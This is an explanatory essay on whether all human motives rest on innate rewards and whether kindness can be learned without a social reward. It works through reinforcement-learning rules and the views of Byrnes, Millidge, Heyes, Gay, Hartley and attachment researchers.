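# Whether all motives rest on innate rewards, and whether kindness can be learned without a social one

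## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Animals and people find some things good or bad from birth. For example, food is good to a hungry infant and pain is bad. Adults mostly want other things, such as money, a clean kitchen or a brother's recovery from an illness. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long asked how people come to want these things, and whether all these later wants still depend on the innate ones. Kindness is an awkward case because the kind person gives something up while somebody else benefits.

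In October 2024, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms with an eye to AI safety, discussed this question in the comments under his post *Against empathy-by-default*. A commenter had written that in almost every environment people get positive feedback for being nice, and so come to feel good about it. Byrnes assumed they agreed that all motives rest, directly or indirectly, on innate rewards such as eating when hungry. The commenter seemed to him to be claiming that being nice comes to feel good without any innate reward for niceness, because the brain learns that niceness tends to lead to food and to safety from pain. Byrnes strongly disagreed with that claim, and he doubted that the commenter believed it either.

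That exchange raises two questions. The first is whether every learned motive must rest on innate rewards. The second is whether non-social innate rewards, such as food, warmth and freedom from pain, could be enough to produce kindness. Byrnes answers yes to the first and no to the second.

### Reward, learned value and valence

When a hungry three-year-old eats a biscuit, the taste and the food in her stomach set off a signal in her brain that she did not have to learn. This signal is a primary reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes insists that the reward is the signal and not the biscuit, and he dislikes the term "primary reward" because many papers use it for the food itself. An innate drive is the circuit that produces the signal, and the genome specifies this circuit. Byrnes places these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem and guesses that people have dozens of them. He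 counts aversions among them, so pain produces a negative reward.

The reward function is the rule that assigns an amount of reward to each event. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen where the fridge has a value of zero and the chocolate bar inside it has a value of ten. Rigoli uses the term more broadly than Byrnes does, also including things that a person has learned to want for their own sake. The narrower use is safer here, because if the reward function can include learned wants, it becomes too easy to say that a motive rests on it.

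Learned value is how good or bad something seems because of the rewards that have followed it. It can stop matching the reward itself, as happened in an experiment Rigoli recounts. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. Once pressing brought food again, the full rats gave up after a few tries. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so its learned value stayed high until they tasted it on a full stomach.

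If the girl often gives her crying brother her toy rabbit, and their mother smiles and hands her a biscuit each time, the idea of sharing may start to attract her. Byrnes calls this kind of momentary pull or push "valence", and in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) he treats it as a property of a thought. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and may turn into action, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and searches for another. Sharing can therefore repel or attract the girl, depending on whether she is thinking "my rabbit is gone" or "he has stopped crying". Valence is also different from pleasure. Someone might climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence.

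### Two rules for learning from reward

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 a simple rule for how learned value changes. For a single cue or act it comes to this:

V(t+1) = V(t) + a(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the learned value of the act, here sharing, on occasion t, and V(t+1) is its value on the next occasion. R(t) is the reward received on occasion t. The prediction error, R(t) − V(t), is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error added to V(t) to give V(t+1).

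Suppose the biscuit is worth 10, a is 0.2, and the value of sharing starts at zero. After one biscuit the value is 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and it keeps rising towards 10. Then the mother stops giving biscuits. R(t) is now 0, the error turns negative, and sharing loses a fifth of its remaining value each time. Ten unrewarded acts reduce it from 10 to about 1. Psychologists call this decline extinction. The same process that gave sharing its value has removed most of it, and much of the dispute over kindness is about whether real brains behave this way.

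Under Rescorla and Wagner's full rule, when several cues are present, the learner compares the reward with the sum of the cues' values. If the girl already expects a biscuit whenever her mother is in the room, the biscuit is no surprise, so sharing gains little value from it.

Kindness often pays late, if it pays at all, and the 1972 rule has no way to handle a chain of events. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, developed a method that does. At each step the learner computes a temporal-difference error:

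r + gV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the present situation, s' is the next one, and r is the reward received between them. V(s) and V(s') are learned values, the total reward the learner expects from each situation onward, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, determines how much less. The learner then adds the learning rate times the error to V(s).

The scene has three steps: the girl shares, her mother smiles, and the biscuit arrives. With a learning rate of 0.5, a g of 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the first day's smile does not change the value of sharing, because a smile is not yet worth anything to her. When the biscuit arrives, the error is 10, and the value of the smile rises to 5. When her mother smiles on the second day, the error for sharing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of sharing rises to 2.25 before the girl gets that day's biscuit.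 The smile has become a conditioned reinforcer, a once neutral event that an animal will work for because it came before a primary reward. After many days, the value of the smile settles at 10 and the value of sharing at 9.

If the biscuits stop for good, the value of the smile falls back to zero, and the value of sharing then falls to zero too. But suppose the smile triggers a small primary reward of its own, worth 2. Then r is 2 on the step from sharing to smile, with or without a biscuit, and the value of sharing settles at 2 instead of zero. An innate reward for smiles is therefore part of r. If children merely learn to like smiles, that liking is part of V and lasts only as long as smiles continue to lead to some other reward.

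### Origin, upkeep and aim

The phrase "grounded in primary reward" runs together claims that need separate names.

One claim about a motive's origin is that it exists because primary rewards once followed the thing wanted. Gordon Allport, an American psychologist of personality, accepted something like this in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He thought that every adult purpose began in infancy, but that in the grown person the remaining bond with that beginning is "historical, not functional".

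A stronger claim, about upkeep, is that the motive would fade if reward stopped supporting it. Byrnes holds this view, and writes in *Social drives 1* that the brain soon unlearns a desire unless it captures a lasting pattern in the reward function. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016), defends a similar view he calls reinforcement hedonism, according to which a person's ultimate desires survive only through their association with pleasure.

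A different kind of claim, about aim, is that the person is really after the reward and wants everything else as a means to it. In the vocabulary Garson sets out, a desire is instrumental if the person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help to satisfy some other desire, and ultimate if not. Psychological egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires concern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines psychological hedonism as the thesis that only pleasure and pain move us. It is usually taken as a form of egoism. The standard text for it is Jeremy Bentham's line about pain and pleasure as mankind's "two sovereign masters", but Garson points out that the line also fits a claim about upkeep.

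The girl who shared at three because it earned her biscuits might, at thirty, secretly pay her brother's rent. She could then face a choice between him keeping his flat while she wrongly believes he lost it, and him losing it while she wrongly believes he kept it. The second option would leave her feeling better. If she chooses the first, she is acting to give him a home rather than to comfort herself. Having first learned to share for biscuits doesn't rule that out. The example doesn't prove that people are like this, but it shows that a motive's origin doesn't determine its aim.

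What sustains a desire doesn't determine its aim either. The woman may enjoy picturing her brother at home, and that enjoyment may be why her wish has lasted for decades. On Garson's account, a monk's unsatisfied desire for sex can last his whole life because he enjoys imagining its satisfaction. So Byrnes can hold that all motives depend on primary reward without claiming that everyone is secretly selfish.

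Garson's version relies on pleasure, which may not always accompany reward signals. He concedes that his view would be in trouble if a single cause both produced pleasure and strengthened desires, without the pleasure itself helping to strengthen them. A claim about reward signals would still stand in that case, which is a reason to state upkeep in terms of reward.

### What makes a reward social

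Researchers do not agree on what a social reward is. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, reviews 384 experimental studies that used the term. In studies of people, it covered smiles, attractive faces, signs of approval and the sharing of personal information, while in studies of rodents it covered play, grooming and huddling. The review also describes a disagreement about whether social rewards are innate, which matters more for the present question. Some researchers hold that they are secondary, and that infants acquire them early because other people bring food and shelter. Others hold that babies have a biological preference for happy faces and for touch.

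Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, take the second side and class both smiles and touch as primary rewards. They also doubt that rewards divide neatly into social and non-social. Even money, which seems non-social, would be worthless without a society that agrees to honour it.

For the question about kindness, it is useful to define a social reward narrowly, as a primary reward triggered by other people or animals themselves, through their presence, regard or welfare. A biscuit from the mother's hand doesn't qualify, because a biscuit from the cupboard would be just as rewarding. The commenter's phrase "positive feedback" leaves it unclear whether the reward is social. If the feedback is food, the commenter is making a bold claim about non-social learning. If it is a smile, and smiles are rewarding from birth, the claim already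 assumes a social reward.

Some rewards are still hard to classify as social or nonsocial. A mother's body is warm, her skin is soft and her voice is familiar, and an infant may cling to her for any of these. Warmth looks the least social, since a sunny rock supplies it too. Soft touch is harder to classify. Byrnes supposes, in *Against empathy-by-default*, that a hug feels good because the touch sets off an innate drive in the brainstem, but a piece of fur alone might set off the same drive. A baby hears its mother's voice for weeks before birth, so even a newborn's preference for it could be learned, or could reflect a liking for familiar sounds in general.

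An innate drive can be classed as social by what triggers it or by what it evolved to do. The drive that made Harry Harlow's infant monkeys cling to cloth-covered dummies is not social by the first test, since soft cloth can satisfy it, but it may well be social by the second, if it evolved to keep infants close to their mothers. A drive with that function could still respond to cloth, because a genome can only build detectors for rough signs of a mother, such as softness. The choice of test matters because anyone who wants to derive kindness from non-social rewards has far more to work with if touch and voices count as non-social.

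### Company, approval and concern

"Social motive" is also too coarse a term. The girl may want her brother in the room because playing alone is dull, which is affiliation, or the wish for company. She may want her mother to think her generous, which is a wish for approval. Or she may want her brother to stop being sad, for his sake, which is concern. Each can occur without the others. She can enjoy the company of a child whose feelings don't trouble her, and the woman who pays the rent in secret can act from concern even though she gets neither company nor thanks.

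Byrnes assigns these motives separate rewards. His "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when the friend seems to suffer. His "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when friends and admired people think well of you. He attributes both rewards to one hypothesised circuit, and the drive to think about and interact with other people to another. The rewards do not correspond exactly to the motives, though. Sympathy Reward can teach a person to help a suffering friend, but Byrnes notes that it can also teach her to look away, since that stops the unpleasant signal just as well.

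The distinction affects what evidence can prove. If an infant animal seeks company from birth, that is evidence for innate affiliation, but the animal may still not care at all how its companions fare.

### Four answers

Four answers to the question about kindness have defenders. As Byrnes reconstructed it, the commenter's answer is that kindness brings food, safety and help so regularly that its learned value stays high, so the reward function needs nothing social in it. Beren Millidge, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), argues that empathy is a by-product, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will extend those predictions to other people in situations like its own. Byrnes replies that experience soon corrects these extended predictions, and that people care about one another because the genome supplies rewards triggered by other people's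 happiness and regard. Allport's theory points to a fourth answer, since he denied the claim about upkeep. He held that a motive can begin as a means to something else and later continue without it, as when a mother who first tends her child for fear of the neighbours comes to love the child.

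## The view that kindness is learned because it pays

In 1731 John Gay, an English clergyman, published an essay that traced kindness back to self-interest. He owes his reputation to this one work (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). Gay relied on association, the tendency of one idea to call up another that has often accompanied it. *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* distinguishes two steps in his account. People associate the idea of their own happiness with the idea of other people's, which gives them benevolent motives. They then recognise how closely their happiness depends on everyone else's, and so come to approve of benevolence.

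On Gay's view, the three-year-old who shares for biscuits could grow into a kind adult through repeated association of this kind, with many people, throughout childhood. This could happen even if she began by liking only food and similar pleasures.

Gay was answering the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who held in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (1725) that people have an instinct to benevolence and a universal moral sense that makes them approve of virtue. Hutcheson granted that self-interest gives people further reasons to behave well, and he counted pity among these, along with honour and shame. He also argued that if affection depended only on benefits received, people would feel the same about a fertile field as they do about a generous friend. Someone on Gay's side can reply that a farmer gains nothing by trying to cheer up a field, whereas people who cheer up their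 friends often get something back.

Gay thought that Hutcheson had described people's feelings correctly, but that calling kindness an instinct explained very little and came close to the discredited doctrine of innate ideas. That complaint is weaker now, because a claim about instinct can be a claim about a particular brain circuit, which researchers can look for.

David Hartley, a physician who credited Gay with the idea, built a psychology on it in *Observations on Man* (1749). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hartley lists six sources of "intellectual" pleasure and pain in his theory: imagination, ambition, self-interest, sympathy, feeling towards God and the moral sense. They develop out of one another's failures. Ambition, for example, brings discontent as well as satisfaction, and the discontent pushes a person towards a more calculating self-interest, which has insoluble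 problems of its own. Hartley also held that sympathy "new models" self-interest, so a person who begins by seeking her own pleasures can end up with a different idea of her interest. John Stuart Mill later made a similar point about means that become ends.

### How a mother becomes a reward

Gay and Hartley argued from everyday observation. In the 1940s several American psychologists tried to base the idea on experiments, so they had to say which pleasures come first.

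Clark Hull proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that a bodily need such as hunger or thirst creates an unpleasant state called drive, and that reducing this drive strengthens whatever behavior came just before. A neutral event that regularly accompanies this relief becomes rewarding too. Hull's Yale colleagues John Dollard and Neal Miller applied the idea to children. A baby's hunger nearly always ends with the mother there, so at six feeds a day, her face and voice accompany relief more than two thousand times in the first year.

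Miller showed in 1948 that a learned motive can drive further learning. He gave rats electric shocks in a white compartment until they ran into a black one to escape. He then switched off the shocks and shut the door between the compartments, and the rats learned to turn a small wheel that opened it. Since there was no longer any shock to escape, their learned fear of the white compartment must have motivated them. Robert Sears took the further step of supposing that affection for a mother is also a learned motive. With Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin, he interviewed 379 mothers for *Patterns of Child Rearing* (1957), and he treated a young child's clinging and bids for attention as a secondary drive that grows out of early care.

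Psychologists later gave up much of Hull's scheme. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recounts how theories in which good things attract an animal largely replaced the idea that reward is the reduction of an unpleasant drive. The claim about mothers doesn't depend on Hull's account of reward, though. It requires that food produce a primary reward, whether by ending hunger or by tasting good, and that the mother come with the food.

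Jacob Gewirtz described in more detail what would then happen between mother and baby. LibreTexts' *How do we draw Gewirtz’s theory of attachment?*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains his theory. A newborn wants food, warmth and safety without having to learn to. The caregiver supplies them, so her looks, voice and smell become conditioned reinforcers and cues that rewards are coming. When she appears, the baby follows her with his eyes, babbles and wiggles, even before she feeds him. This behaviour rewards her, so she feeds and holds him more readily, and the way he looks and moves becomes a cue for her. Gewirtz counted an attachment as stronger when mother and baby controlled more of each other's behaviour, or did so in more settings.

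In a 1969 passage that LibreTexts quotes, Gewirtz describes the needs he means as "in particular food, water, and the removal of noxious stimuli", none of which is social. The mother meets all of these needs, so a baby who has just eaten should still be drawn to her, because he may be cold or sore.

The mother's side is harder to explain in these terms. Her baby's wiggling doesn't feed her, so food can't explain why she likes it. When he stops crying, the end of an unpleasant noise may reward her, which would not require an innate social reward. But to explain why she enjoys his smiles, Gewirtz would have to assume either that such smiles brought her something else in the past or that she likes them innately.

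The theory is also mainly about wanting to be near others rather than caring about their welfare. Harlow used cloth and wire dummies to test whether food explains even an infant monkey's wish to have its mother near.

### The caregiver who keeps the body going

The modern form of the theory replaces feeding with the upkeep of the whole body. *Growing a social brain* (Atzil, Gao and colleagues, 2018) starts from allostasis, the process by which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them. Atzil and Barrett (2017) had already described this as what the brain is fundamentally designed for. A newborn can't regulate her body alone. Her mother feeds her, holds her to keep her warm, supports her immune system with breast milk, and calms her by singing and touch. Atzil and colleagues define social species as those whose members regulate one another's bodies in this way. They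 propose that this dependence is enough to make a baby attend to people and grow attached to them, without any brain system that evolved specifically for affiliation.

Suppose a newborn's blood sugar drops and she cries. Her mother comes and feeds her, and her blood sugar rises. According to Atzil and colleagues, after many such feeds the mother's arrival alone leads the anterior insula, a brain region that combines signals from inside the body with sights and sounds, to predict the rise. The baby's body then prepares for it, for instance by releasing insulin. They describe the learning with this rule:

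m(new) = m(old) + t(x − m(old))

Here m is the change the brain predicts, x is the change that occurs, and t is the weight given to the error. This has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule for a single cue, with a prediction in place of a learned value, except that t gets smaller as the predictions get more certain. If the baby expects her mother's arrival to raise her blood sugar by 9 units and one day no milk comes, her expectation drops to 4.5 when t is 0.5, but only to 8.1 when t is 0.1. So a baby who has long had dependable care would hardly revise her view of her mother after one missed feed.

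Dependable care should also help the baby to form a concept of her mother in the first place. Atzil and colleagues write this as a form of Bayes' rule:

P(mommy | body, senses) ∝ P(mommy) × P(body | mommy) × P(senses | mommy)

The baby's confidence that this is "mommy" depends on how confident she already was, and on how well her bodily feelings and the face and voice she perceives match what usually happens when her mother is there. If a mother is too depressed to respond regularly, her face will be less reliably paired with relief. Atzil and colleagues predict that her child will then have trouble acquiring social concepts.

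People can predict things without wanting them, however. Someone can learn that dark clouds mean rain without coming to like clouds. Atzil and colleagues connect prediction to motivation by treating the restoration of bodily balance as a reward. What the baby learns about her mother then becomes rewarding because it has so often accompanied this relief.

Part of Atzil and colleagues' evidence comes from brain imaging. In adults, social tasks involve two large networks, the salience network and the default mode network, which also help to regulate the body. In newborns these networks are barely detectable. Activity in the main parts of the default mode network is not synchronized until about six months, and the network keeps maturing into late adolescence. Atzil and colleagues conclude that humans are born without the brain systems that support adult social behavior. But they concede that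 this doesn't rule out an inborn social system, because an innate circuit can emerge only with experience. The evidence is also mostly about the cortex, while the innate drives that Byrnes proposes are in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These drives could be working in a newborn whose cortical networks are still immature.

Experiments on rats give better evidence that upbringing matters. Some rat mothers care for their pups much more than others, and their daughters tend to take after them. When researchers gave the daughters of inattentive mothers to attentive ones, the daughters grew up to be attentive mothers. Genes alone therefore can't explain the resemblance. But the result doesn't explain why any rat finds pups worth looking after. All rats might have an innate reward for contact with pups, and early care might strengthen or weaken it.

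Atzil and colleagues also cite a review of animal learning that found no mechanism dedicated to social learning. Byrnes could accept this, because his claim is about what the reward function contains, and a general learning rule can work on social rewards just as well as on food.

All the primary rewards in this theory are changes in the baby's own body, such as more sugar in the blood or a steadier temperature. None is social if rewards are classified by what triggers them, since a feeding tube and an incubator could supply many of them. Voices and touch are again hard to classify. If singing calms a newborn who has learned nothing about voices, Atzil and colleagues could count that as allostatic too. They suggest that newborn behaviour that looks social may become social only after babies have connected people with relief. Someone else could call the same response a small social reward,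 so the disagreement would be partly about words.

So far, the theory explains why a child would want company. Atzil and colleagues go a little further. They say babies learn within several months to match their mother's rhythms to steady themselves, and then begin to use the same skill to affect her state. As children grow up, they become experts at reading other people's bodily needs. But a con man could use this expertise as well as a nurse could, so the theory still doesn't explain why people would use it kindly.

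Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) look for one in the energy that a brain uses. Surprises use energy because the brain has to learn from them. Other people are easier to predict when you do what they expect, so everyone has a selfish reason to conform, which they feel as a sense that they should. Theriault and colleagues use this to explain altruistic behaviour and why people follow arbitrary customs without the threat of punishment. If the girl's family expects her to share, keeping the rabbit to herself will make their reactions harder to predict. But this explains only as much kindness as other people expect. In a gang that expected cruelty, the same mechanism would favour cruelty. It also gives the grown woman no obvious reason to pay her brother's rent in secret.

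### Niceness as a correct prediction

The commenter who argued with Byrnes under *Against empathy-by-default* also began with helpless young. In a very social species whose young can rarely look after themselves, an animal's own well-being often depends on the well-being of others. If it gives them something, even just a smile, they may be more likely to feed it. The commenter thought this might need no extra circuitry, although it could build on something like grooming or infant care, and acknowledged that freeloading might evolve and make the arrangement unstable.

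Byrnes replied with an example from his own life. Throughout his childhood it was illegal and dangerous for him to drive, but he began driving without hesitation as soon as he was old enough. When he was small it was also in his interest for his parents to be healthy and happy, and that stopped being true once he could support himself. He asked why, if people drop other childhood habits so easily, they would keep the habit of caring about their parents' well-being.

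The commenter's answer is the best argument on this side of the dispute. The commenter said that people keep being nice because they correctly predict that it's in their interest, not out of inertia. Byrnes started driving because he correctly saw that his situation had changed. The situation hardly changes with niceness, because other people respond well to it in almost every environment. If that is true, the prospect of extinction is no objection, since the rewards for niceness never stop for long.

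The commenter applied this to people who change communities. A religious person who moves to a big city may find that people there respond poorly to Bible quotations, and will soon learn to do something else, but being nice will still work. The commenter claimed that people who have lived in more varied communities tend to develop a more general morality. The commenter also claimed that many psychopaths learned their antisocial behaviour in abusive homes where kindness brought them no benefit, and that many can behave well in stable environments with "strong social feedback".

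The commenter cited no studies for these claims, and even if they are true, they don't settle whether kindness can be learned without an innate social reward. An abusive home might fail to reward kindness, but it might also damage an innate social drive. And if the feedback that keeps a psychopath behaving well is approval, it may already involve a social reward.

Byrnes asked whether all this was supposed to work without any innate social reward, and the commenter said it wasn't. The commenter thought that being nice may predict nice treatment in return, in terms of primary rewards, more strongly than people would guess. But something has to make a friendly environment likely in the first place, and the commenter suggested finding smiles rewarding, an inclination to touch and instincts for infant care. As Byrnes had suspected, the commenter's considered view was that human empathy may involve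 both social instincts and self-interest.

Byrnes associated the stronger claim, that being kind is practically always in a person's interest, with Matthew Barnett, who then explained his own position in the thread. Barnett argued that laws and institutions can give almost everyone selfish reasons to benefit others. Where theft is illegal and people need jobs to earn money, they make a living by being useful. In prosperous societies at peace, even psychopaths usually have nothing to gain by hurting people. Barnett argued that most people learn this and over time come to hold it as a moral principle, which is why they don't betray each other as soon as circumstances change.

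Byrnes objected to that last step. He pointed out that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually good ideas, yet people don't turn these habits into moral rules, and they readily drop them when they stop being useful. He thinks social norms are different because people have an innate drive to do what would impress those they admire. Barnett replied that he hadn't meant that every useful habit becomes a principle. His initial guess was that people moralise what others teach them to see in moral terms. He suspected that this stems from a need for trust, since people would rather leave their things with someone who thinks stealing is wrong than with someone who merely finds it impractical.

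Barnett also explained that by "largely selfish" he meant that people care mostly about themselves, their family, their friends and their tribe, in roughly that order. His position therefore gives less support to the view that kindness is learned from the rewards of food and warmth alone, because that view also has to explain why people care about their family and friends.

### Sharing that pays six times in ten

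The example of the girl with the toy rabbit can show the effect of reliable repayment. Suppose she gets food worth 10 on a random 60% of the occasions when she shares, and nothing on the others. The learning rate is 0.2, and the value of sharing starts at zero. Smiles and thanks are not rewarding in themselves.

The average reward is 6, and by the Rescorla-Wagner rule the expected value of sharing after n acts is:

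6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

This comes to 1.2 after one act, about 4.0 after five and about 5.4 after ten, and it settles at 6. When the value is 6, the prediction error is 4 if food comes, which raises the value by 0.8, and −6 if it doesn't, which lowers the value by 1.2. Six rises of 0.8 balance four falls of 1.2, since both total 4.8. Any one girl's value keeps varying around 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

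The commenter's main point is right in this case. Sharing has come to attract the girl, and its value is neither a mistake nor a leftover from infancy. The value of 6 already accounts for the four times in ten that she gets nothing.

Sharing also means doing without her rabbit. If that loss counts as −3 each time, the value of sharing settles at 3, and sharing is worth it on average as long as food follows more than 30% of the time. But four girls in ten will get nothing the first time they share, and for them the value of sharing drops to −0.6. If they do only what attracts them, they will stop and never find out that sharing is worth it on average. Parents who insist on sharing could keep them sharing, and so could an innate pleasure in smiles, which is one of the mechanisms the commenter suggested.

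Accurate prediction can also work against kindness. The 60% could be an average of two equally common situations, with food following 90% of the time when the girl's mother is watching and 30% of the time when she isn't. Once the girl can tell these situations apart, sharing would be worth 9 to her when her mother is watching and 3 when she isn't, before subtracting the 3 she loses by sharing. She would then gain nothing by sharing in secret. Byrnes agrees that people can be kind for self-interested reasons like these, but he compares such kindness to flattery and expects it to end when it no longer serves their interest.

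Even where sharing keeps its full value, the calculation doesn't show whether the girl cares about her brother, because it doesn't include his feelings. Suppose she held out her rabbit while her mother was looking and snatched it back afterwards. If the food came just as often, the value of this trick would also settle at 6.

If she learns by the temporal-difference method, she does come to value something about her brother. When he regularly stops crying just before the food arrives, his quiet becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and she will work to bring it about, perhaps by singing to him when the rabbit is lost. This looks much more like concern, but so far she has learned to value only his quiet. His silence would please her just as much if he had merely given up on anyone coming to comfort him, unless food had followed only when he really felt better.

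## The view that concern for others is a by-product of learning about oneself

The girl learned to value her brother's quiet because food kept arriving just as he stopped crying. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that she could come to care about his comfort even if it never brought her anything. Her brain treats her own pain as bad and represents his pain in much the same way, so it will tend to treat his pain as bad too. Millidge calls the argument "pretty speculative". He is arguing against the common assumption that empathy is a special ability that evolved because animals that help others tend to get help in return.

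### From one's own pain to someone else's

The argument starts from a problem any brain has to solve, which is how to predict the reward in situations it has never been in. Innate drives produce a very simple signal, little more than an amount of good or bad, but the cortex builds a detailed model of the world that can be in an enormous number of states, nearly all of them new. The girl has never jumped off this wall, but she needs to expect that it would hurt before she tries it. Her brain therefore learns from past situations, and the rewards that came with them, to predict the reward in situations she has only imagined. Millidge calls the part that does this a learnt reward model, and unlike the reward function, it only estimates the reward.

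The next step in the argument is that the cortex's pattern of activity for "I have scraped my knee" has a lot in common with its pattern for "he has scraped his knee", since both involve knees, blood and stinging. Millidge points out that a brain with separate concepts for itself and for everyone else would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. Nothing the girl learned about plasters from her own knee would help her with her brother's. Millidge thinks the efficiency of shared concepts also explains mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same thing. He considers them no stranger than cells that respond to an object wherever it appears in view.

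The predictor makes similar predictions for similar patterns. Once it has learned that the girl's own scraped knee is bad, it will also assign a negative value to her brother's. Millidge says it "mis-generalizes", because she won't feel his pain. But her brain uses these predictions to choose what to do, so fetching him a plaster now appeals to her.

Millidge thinks that the same kind of error occurs in two places. One is the reward predictor, which he locates in the basal ganglia and a midbrain area that supplies them with dopamine. An error there makes a person want to help. The other is a system around the amygdala that predicts bodily reactions such as flinching, where an error makes a person wince at someone else's injury. He treats the ability to work out what other people are thinking as separate. Any good model of the world will include it, because other people's thoughts affect what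 happens next, but it need not come with concern for them. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise its reward and could model a person's distress in full detail only to exploit them.

### Who should get empathy, and who loses it

If the effect depends on how similar two patterns of activity are, people should feel more for those who resemble them. Millidge says studies find that people do empathise more with members of their own group, and with species more closely related to humans. He also expects empathy in essentially all mammals, and in birds, because their brains have the same division between innate reward circuits and a general learning system. He mentions elephants and dolphins that look after injured companions, apes that comfort the loser of a fight, and rats that go without food when getting it would shock another rat.

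These observations are only weak evidence for Millidge's explanation over others. Natural selection for helping relatives and allies would also produce more empathy for similar individuals. Millidge suggests that bigger brains may have more empathy because they form better concepts, but that they may also make finer distinctions, which would reduce it. So finding either more or less empathy in animals with bigger brains wouldn't clearly count against him. A commenter under *Against empathy-by-default* pointed out that territorial mammals and most non-mammals show no general empathy.

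People are often cruel, so Millidge needs to explain why the effect disappears. He thinks that evolution has strengthened empathy in some situations, partly through the hormone oxytocin, and suppressed it in others. He cites a study of brain activity in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first showed an empathic response to people on both sides, and then suppressed it for the other side. Evolution couldn't have determined in advance who the enemy would be, so Millidge infers that the cortex learns whom to exclude. He thinks this may be why mass killings usually follow a long period of propaganda that dehumanises the victims.

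This account is a problem for Millidge's main argument. An enemy's broken arm differs from a friend's only in whose arm it is. If the adolescents' brains could learn to discount pain on that basis, they should also be able to learn that a friend's broken arm doesn't hurt the adolescents themselves. Millidge needs to explain why they would learn to distinguish an enemy's pain from a friend's, but not a friend's pain from their own.

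His treatment of psychopathy has a similar gap. He argues that besides lacking empathy, psychopaths take pathological risks, feel emotions weakly and learn poorly from punishment, and that their amygdalas tend to be underactive. He takes this to mean that their reward predictors work badly in general, so their responses to their own pain generalize little to other people's. But the same abnormality would also impair an innate social drive that works through the amygdala.

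### Distress that comes at the same time as other people's

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), also derives shared feelings from ordinary learning, but without relying on a mistaken guess about a new situation. She argues that people often see or hear signs of a feeling while having that feeling themselves, and that the signs come to evoke the feeling, just as a bell can make a dog salivate.

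Crying is the simplest case. When a baby cries, she hears crying and feels distress at the same time, so the sound becomes linked to the feeling. Later, another baby's cry will upset her. She can't learn about facial expressions this way because she can't see her own face. Heyes thinks she learns to link them to feelings through people who imitate her. Western infents spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. During this time, mother and baby match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and the mother copies the baby in 79% of cases. People also learn by reacting to the same event together, as when football fans see others wince just when they are disappointed themselves.

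Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, and many researchers take this as evidence that empathy is innate. Heyes doubts this because newborns cry less at the cries of older infants, which sound less like their own, and one study found that they cry most at recordings of themselves. An innate response to other people's distress should not depend on how much a cry resembles the baby's own. Another study found that babies cried less at their own recorded cries, but they had produced those cries only 30 seconds earlier, so Heyes suspects that the sound had lost its novelty. Her explanation is reasonable, but there are too few studies to settle the question.

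The best evidence that learning can change these responses comes from adults. Basil Englis and colleagues paired the sight of another person's distress with a pleasant experience for the observer. After only 16 such trials, the observers' faces and bodily reactions showed either indifference to the other person's feelings or the opposite feelings. Heyes has found no sign that people learn matching feelings more readily than opposite ones. She grants that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, but says twin studies haven't shown that genes produce the matching itself.

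Her theory avoids one weakness of Millidge's, because it gives the brain less reason to unlearn its fearful response to other people's fear. That response is a useful prediction, since the same fire or angry dog may threaten you both. But the link should weaken in people who often see suffering without suffering themselves. This seems to be true of doctors, who respond less than other people to the sight of pain. The difference appears in their brain activity within 110 milliseconds. Heyes concludes that empathy depends on continued experience, and that exposure to callous behaviour could undermine it.

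Heyes's account also explains something narrower than concern. She defines empathy as a feeling that matches another person's and is caused by it, and she distinguishes this from compassion. She argues that slower, more deliberate processes determine how someone responds to the feeling, and these can lead them to comfort the other person, avoid them or even make things worse. Learned matching could explain why the girl is upset when her brother cries, but not why she then hugs him or leaves the room.

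### Tofu and feta

Byrnes accepts that the brain uses many of the same concepts for oneself and for others, but he objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that people routinely have quite different feelings about similar things. Tofu and feta are both foods, they look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork. But no adult likes feta because they like tofu. They have tasted both and formed a separate opinion of each.

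Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. Both events involve tofu, but he tastes it and feels full only in the first. An adult never confuses the two. The brain has to represent them differently to predict what will happen next, since only one calls for chewing. The reward predictor can therefore learn to value them differently. Byrnes thinks the same reasoning applies to his own happiness and Ahmed's.

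Byrnes does allow for a brief period of confusion. A child who likes tofu may feel good about feta until she tastes it or somebody tells her what it is. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs may feel good on seeing someone else get one. But the baby gets no hug, and the predictor adjusts. He doubts that this feeling would last even five minutes.

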